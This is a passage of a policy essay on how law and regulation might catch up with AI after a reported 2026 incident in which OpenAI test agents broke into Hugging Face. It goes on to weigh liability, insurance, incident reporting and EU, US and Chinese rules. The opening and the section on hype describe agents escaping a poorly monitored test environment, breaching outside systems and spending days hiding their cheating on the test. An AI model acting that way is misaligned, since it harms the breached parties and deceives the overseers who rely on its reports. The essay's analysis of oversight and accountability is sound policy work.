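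No accident investigator had the power to step in either. OpenAI said it would investigate with Hugging Face, but in late July the public still did not know how many agents had taken part or for how long. On 30 September, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 700 had helped to break into Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test. METR depends on AI companies to let it see what happened, whereas an airline cannot refuse to let the National Transportation Safety Board see a flight recorder.

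*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. A year earlier, he and Senator Dick Durbin had introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products. Other senators worried that strict rules would let China take the lead. Ruben Gallego doubted this because he thought a government that censors the internet so heavily was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked.

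Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already apply. But many computer crime laws require proof that a person intended the crime, and in this case no person did. He suggested strict liability when an AI agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. On a strict reading, that rule would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody and hit a website for software developers rather than critical infrastructure. The reporting laws have the same weakness, because they apply only once an accident is serious or close to it, whereas air crash investigators also learn from near misses.

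Congress had passed no law in response by early December. The day before the hearing, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. LASST is not seeking money. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It may argue that only Hugging Face can sue over a break-in to its own systems, an objection similar to the one that ended the challenges to the asbestos ban.

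LASST's lawyers also represent the plaintiffs in the larger suit, dated 12 November. It accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition, largely on the ground that they are building something they describe as potentially catastrophic and do not know how to control. California's courts are fairly willing to let campaign groups sue under this law. In 2023 the state's highest court let a doctors' association sue because it had spent staff time responding to the practice it objected to. It will be much harder to persuade a judge to restrain five of the largest AI developers over harm that mostly has not happened yet.

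### Does the hype point to the wrong fixes?

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach, such as OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident", steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. She disagrees with the popular view that the lesson of the breach is that AI went rogue.

There is good evidence for part of Klonick's argument. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was not truly sealed off. She has audited systems in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents doing internal work, but by default does not monitor models that are being tested. These are ordinary security failures, and the novelty of the technology does little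 to excuse them. Birkland's finding that disasters tend to obscure their own causes also supports Klonick, since everyone at the Senate hearing had a remedy they had already favoured before July.

The agents' behaviour still matters, even though better containment would have stopped them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "warning shots". An OpenAI employee said models had escaped from test environments before, and that nobody could block every route a creative model might find. Both explanations can be true, and they suggest different rules. Klonick's explanation is more useful for deciding what a regulator could require now, because inspectors can check whether a company isolates and monitors its tests, while nobody yet has a comparable check for whether a model will try to escape.

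### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, including whether any of the victims were in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

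It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far it reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. OpenAI used two models in the test, and Klonick describes only one as unreleased, so the exemption may not apply to the other. The company could also argue that the breach came in July, a few weeks before the Commission could punish it.

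EU law gives people harmed by AI less help than the European Commission planned in 2022. The AI Liability Directive it proposed that year would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The new Product Liability Directive covers AI and contains similar presumptions, but it does not help people wrongly refused a job or a loan by an AI system. They still have to rely on national law, and usually have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine.

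### Licensing by another name in the United States

The United States has no comparable statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which AI companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis in October concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

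The description seems right, since a company that can't sell a model until officials are satisfied needs their permission, whatever the order's wording. But the licence is unusual compared with drug approval, where a company knows what evidence the FDA wants and can go to court if the FDA rejects that evidence unreasonably. The government has not published the tests an AI model must pass, and in November The Information reported that it was refusing to release information about the framework. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the rules on public consultation and court review that let State Farm save the airbag requirement. Officials could therefore stop a dangerous model quickly, but they could just as easily stop a safe one or favour one company over another, and outsiders would have no way to tell which they were doing.

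State laws are more open and much weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report the most serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet. According to Booth, no law governs the security of models that companies use only internally, and the agents got out during such use.

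Even these laws have powerful opponents. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, AI companies would have a statutory shield like the gun industry's, at least against regulators.

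### China

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, sooner than the EU or any American state. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering some services to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label content made by AI. The government enforces these rules, but they are mostly about what a chatbot may say, and political control of speech is a large part of their purpose.

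Chinese officials have begun to talk more about other dangers. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI, with safety standards for every stage from development to use. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that advanced models were showing signs of escaping human control. Neither publication imposes a legal duty. Chinese users would also struggle to hold a company to account without the government's support, because China has nothing like the independent state prosecutors, contingency-fee lawyers and wide-ranging discovery that exposed the tobacco companies.

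## Can AI wait for the same process, or can the conditions be created early?

The nine American industries that got effective rules took 35 years on average. If AI takes as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT, it will get them in 2057. Some lawyers and researchers think that is too long to wait. They want to act before a disaster happens, by creating the conditions that helped earlier industries get effective rules. Whether that makes sense depends on how much AI differs from boilers, cars and reactors.

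### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than the earlier technologies did. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) recalls arguing in September 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. About two years later, he writes that they are emerging. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Courts are slow by comparison. If a jury hears the first ChatGPT case in 2029, it may well be judging a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Rules that don't depend on technical details, such as a duty to report accidents, need not change with every new model.

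A car regulator also only has to understand cars, whereas one AI model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on its own. A flaw in it could affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, and no existing regulator covers all of them. Parson found that control worked worse when a technology was a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries. But he found that it worked well when there were only a few competent operators, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Regulating how those companies build and test their models should therefore be easier than regulating everything people do with them.

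Some AI harms are easy to trace because there is a record of what a chatbot told someone, but others may be impossible to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that when a hacker uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Whether a harm can be traced depends largely on how the company releases its model. The company can log how people use a model on its own servers, but if anyone can download the model, there may be no log. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes that liability can encourage companies to make their models downloadable, which is riskier, because victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

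AI differs most from earlier technologies in the worst harm it could cause. Asbestos and tobacco killed enormous numbers of people, but slowly enough for others to sue and change the law. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, there might be no chance to fix the law afterwards. Experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is, but no company could pay for the damage, so the threat of liability would do little to prevent it. Liability might even make matters worse. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would otherwise go bankrupt.

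Nuclear power is the best precedent for acting before a disaster, because private companies needed a licence from the start. But the government already controlled the technology, and the companies wanted government help. AI companies had hundreds of millions of users before anyone seriously proposed licensing them.

Rivalry between governments is another obstacle, because each fears strict rules will let the other get ahead. Chatham House thinks a crisis is most likely to produce lasting international rules if it hurts all the major powers about equally, and an AI accident might hurt only one of them. Still, rivalry did not stop Congress from licensing reactors during the Cold War, or the two sides from agreeing to treaties after Chernobyl. Rivals can also adopt similar rules at home for their own reasons. China's leaders have called for the country to prepare for AI emergencies, and *Emergency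 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the testing and safety plans of leading AI companies elsewhere would fit well into China's existing system for handling emergencies.

### The case for using existing law

Many AI harms are new versions of familiar ones, and existing institutions can deal with them. The FDA can already act against an unsafe medical device that uses AI, and the car safety agency can recall a self-driving car. Courts can also hold a company to a higher standard than is usual in its industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio, although most tugboats did not have one. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company careless for ignoring a published safety standard, even a voluntary one.

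Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can handle most AI harms if judges adapt it a little. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer from this alone that the company had been careless. Where causation is hard to prove, judges could relax the usual rules, as they did for asbestos. He found no case in which an AI company argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did. The companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions, and juries are used to deciding whether precautions were reasonable.

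Early rules can also fix mistakes in place. The steamboat law of 1838 ordered crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which may have caused explosions. AI rules could go out of date even faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is highly capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. As training becomes more efficient, companies will be able to build equally capable models with fewer calculations. (The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission add models below the threshold.)

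This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into statutes, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report accidents or carry insurance, because regulators can revise the details as they learn. Existing law also doesn't deal with the largest harms. Ramakrishnan makes the best case for existing law and still concludes that it is not enough, partly because the fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. He wants the law to require AI companies to investigate the risks and independent bodies to check that they do it properly.

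### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. He reasons that nobody could collect damages after the worst AI disasters, so he would have courts award punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents that arise from the same kind of risk.

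Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $1 million of damage, and the company's conduct also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uninsurable $1 trillion loss. The expected value of that loss is $100 million. The company would pay the victims $1 million for the actual damage and about $100 million in punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

This assumes that conduct of this kind always leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If it did so only one time in ten, a company deciding how careful to be would expect to pay $10 million. The award would have to be $1 billion to give it the right incentive.

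The award also depends on someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

| Estimated chance of the $1 trillion loss | Added award |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million |

In an ordinary American trial, each side would hire experts and the jury would choose between them. Weil hopes that AI safety researchers will help work out the damages, but they may disagree widely. In the 1970s, insurers and the government disagreed fifty-fold about how often reactors would have serious accidents. A disagreement that large could turn a $100 million award into $2 million or $5 billion. A permanent panel of experts would at least give similar companies similar figures, though the figures might still be wrong.

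American law would have to change too. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and that no court has based them on a harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Even a statute might fail. The Supreme Court held in a 2007 tobacco case that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt. A legislature might do better to call the payment a fine and give it to the government.

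Weil's proposal is meant to reproduce traceable harm, the condition most clearly linked to faster rules. A court can often identify who caused a small accident, even if no court could hear a case about a catastrophe. The history of asbestos supports making companies pay early, because damages that came decades later had little effect on the executives who made the decisions. But no industry has paid damages on this basis, so nobody knows how companies would respond.

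The most serious objection is that there may be no small accidents to sue over. Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well if AI companies expect such accidents to be rare. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could train its agents not to break into other firms' computers during tests, yet leave them just as capable of doing so later. Weil proposes basing the award partly on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate that reduction too.

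### Reporting accidents and near misses

A company that might have to pay $100 million for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. Aviation does nearly the opposite. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and doing so usually protects their licences.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems, most of them in medicine, transport and computer security. It recommends requiring AI developers to report a short list of serious events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. A long list would bury the important reports among trivial ones, and voluntary reporting alone usually misses many events. The paper also recommends sending reports to existing agencies where possible, so that the FDA would hear about a faulty medical device and the aviation authorities about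 a dangerous incident in the air.

California already requires the largest AI developers to report some incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Ortega proposes a definition of "incident" that would catch problems earlier. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write down its reasons for thinking the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened those reasons would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack a power grid, and a user showed that it could, the company would have 24 hours to tell the government.

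Ortega's plan covers only models that the public can already use, so as written it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. He accepts that companies could write similar documents for models they use internally. Since dangerous behaviour may first appear in testing, it would make sense to include those models from the beginning.

Incident reporting would give outsiders regular access to internal evidence that they previously had to get through leaks and lawsuits. In the earlier industries, such evidence made little difference to how quickly rules arrived, but it often came out only after decades of harm. The best support for incident reporting comes from air safety, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. Waiting also carries a risk. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that compulsory reporting of cyber attacks could have started twenty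 years earlier if officials had not expected insurers to collect the data.

But a company can only report what it has noticed, and it may hide even that, as Metabolife did with customer complaints about ephedra. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a company that loses a lawsuit over a harm it had failed to look for or disclose.

The government also needs people who can understand the reports and check whether companies are leaving things out. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024. They also cite an Amazon investment in Anthropic that was 400 times as large.

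### Compulsory insurance

Insurers would need this kind of information too. Cristian Trout wants the government to require the few companies building the most advanced models to insure against particular catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more companies had to buy AI insurance, though he says it did not pay for his research.

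Trout suggests at least $2 billion of cover for each developer. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars, for about 6–10% of the maximum payout. Cover of $300 million would therefore cost between $18 million and $30 million. He doubts insurers would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million. Insurers are currently seeking to exclude AI damage from business policies, and CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of their requests to do so by April 2026.

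Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by them jointly. If they refused, he would have the government force insurance companies to share the risk through a pool. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is unlikely to stand up to the company that owns it.

A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss. Its main purpose is to give an outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer. Trout expects the government to back losses too large for private insurers, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. But if taxpayers bear the largest losses, insurers have little reason to study what might cause them. The current nuclear scheme partly avoids this problem by charging every reactor owner after an accident at any plant. AI companies could share losses the same way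 before the government paid anything.

Catastrophe bonds would be another source of money, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require them. Investors receive regular payments from the AI company but lose the money they put up if a specified disaster happens. They would still need to know how likely the disaster is.

Compulsory insurance would create an organised payer. Nuclear power, the main precedent, gives only moderate support for this approach, because the operators' own institute, INPO, probably did more for safety than the insurance pool. The operators cooperated because they feared that another accident would close all their plants. A mutual for AI companies would work better if they had a similar fear, but it is not clear that they do.

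The best objection is that insurers can't judge the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to repeat the mistakes they made when insuring against cyber attacks, because they lack data and nobody agrees on which AI safeguards work best. Customers may also choose whichever insurer asks the fewest questions, although a single compulsory pool would prevent that. Trout replies that an insurer can cheaply test an AI system by attacking it, which nobody could do to a working reactor. Testing helps only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, and a developer may change it a month later.

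Trout's more modest claim is more convincing. Insurers can require basic precautions without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, as they now require extra security checks when a company's employees log in. They could require an AI developer to seal off its test environments and monitor its agents. A regulator could require the same things, though, so insurance is most useful where no regulator has the power or the staff to do so.

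### Harm that crosses borders

None of this would necessarily help victims in other countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He would have had to work out which country's courts could hear the case and whose law applied. A claim could be harder still if a company in South-East Asia built a medical chatbot from a free American model and the chatbot gave dangerous advice. The patient could probably sue the local company, but it might be unable to pay, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

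Tran looks to treaties on nuclear accidents and schemes for people injured by vaccines. These combine strict liability with shared compensation funds, and some make one company liable for the whole accident, so victims do not have to sue every supplier. Tran does not propose a particular institution for AI. A similar scheme for AI would again provide an organised payer and spare victims from tracing the cause through several companies and countries.

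The main weakness of an international fund for AI accidents is that the United States or China might not join. Treaties on nuclear liability already existed at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but the Soviet Union had not joined them, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad whose land and animals were contaminated. Either country might refuse to join an AI fund if it expected its own companies to pay most of the claims. It would probably be easier to start with a group of friendly countries and require foreign developers to contribute if they want to sell there, although this would not cover models that people can download for free.

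### Writing the law before the crisis

Governments can also prepare for a time when they are more willing to act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), recommends drafting treaties and emergency procedures now. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerator gases that strongly warm the climate. American-led negotiators had a full draft ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016.

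Such a draft would set out in advance what countries must do and how others would check that they had done it. Chatham House wants the drafts written in separate parts, because nobody knows what sort of crisis will happen. A plan for an AI-designed virus would be of little use after AI agents had crashed the financial system. Chatham House also wants governments to define which events would trigger emergency powers, such as the power to demand a company's data or temporarily restrict its system, and to make those powers subject to the courts.

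Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants rehearsed responses to imaginary AI crises and wanted governments to agree beforehand on when to escalate. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon of proposals from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends that Britain give ministers the power to restrict access to a model during a crisis. Some preparation has already been tested on a small scale. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo urging people to plan for a sudden crisis, reports that some people who had made plans found them very helpful after the Hugging Face breach.

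Drafting a remedy for AI in advance recreates the condition that least explains why regulation caught up with some technologies and not others, because every industry had at least a partial draft. Congress had a well-researched draft on boilers in 1838 and still passed a weak law. The most important clause of the 1938 drug law was written only after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed people, but experienced officials were there to help write it. Paying for a permanent staff of experts may therefore be more useful than perfecting the text of a treaty.

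Chatham House admits that governments will use a draft only if they have the political will at the time. A ready-made law can also pass before anyone has established what caused the disaster, as the USA Patriot Act did. Emergency AI powers would be safer if they expired after a few months unless the legislature renewed them, and if an independent investigation had to report before the renewal vote.
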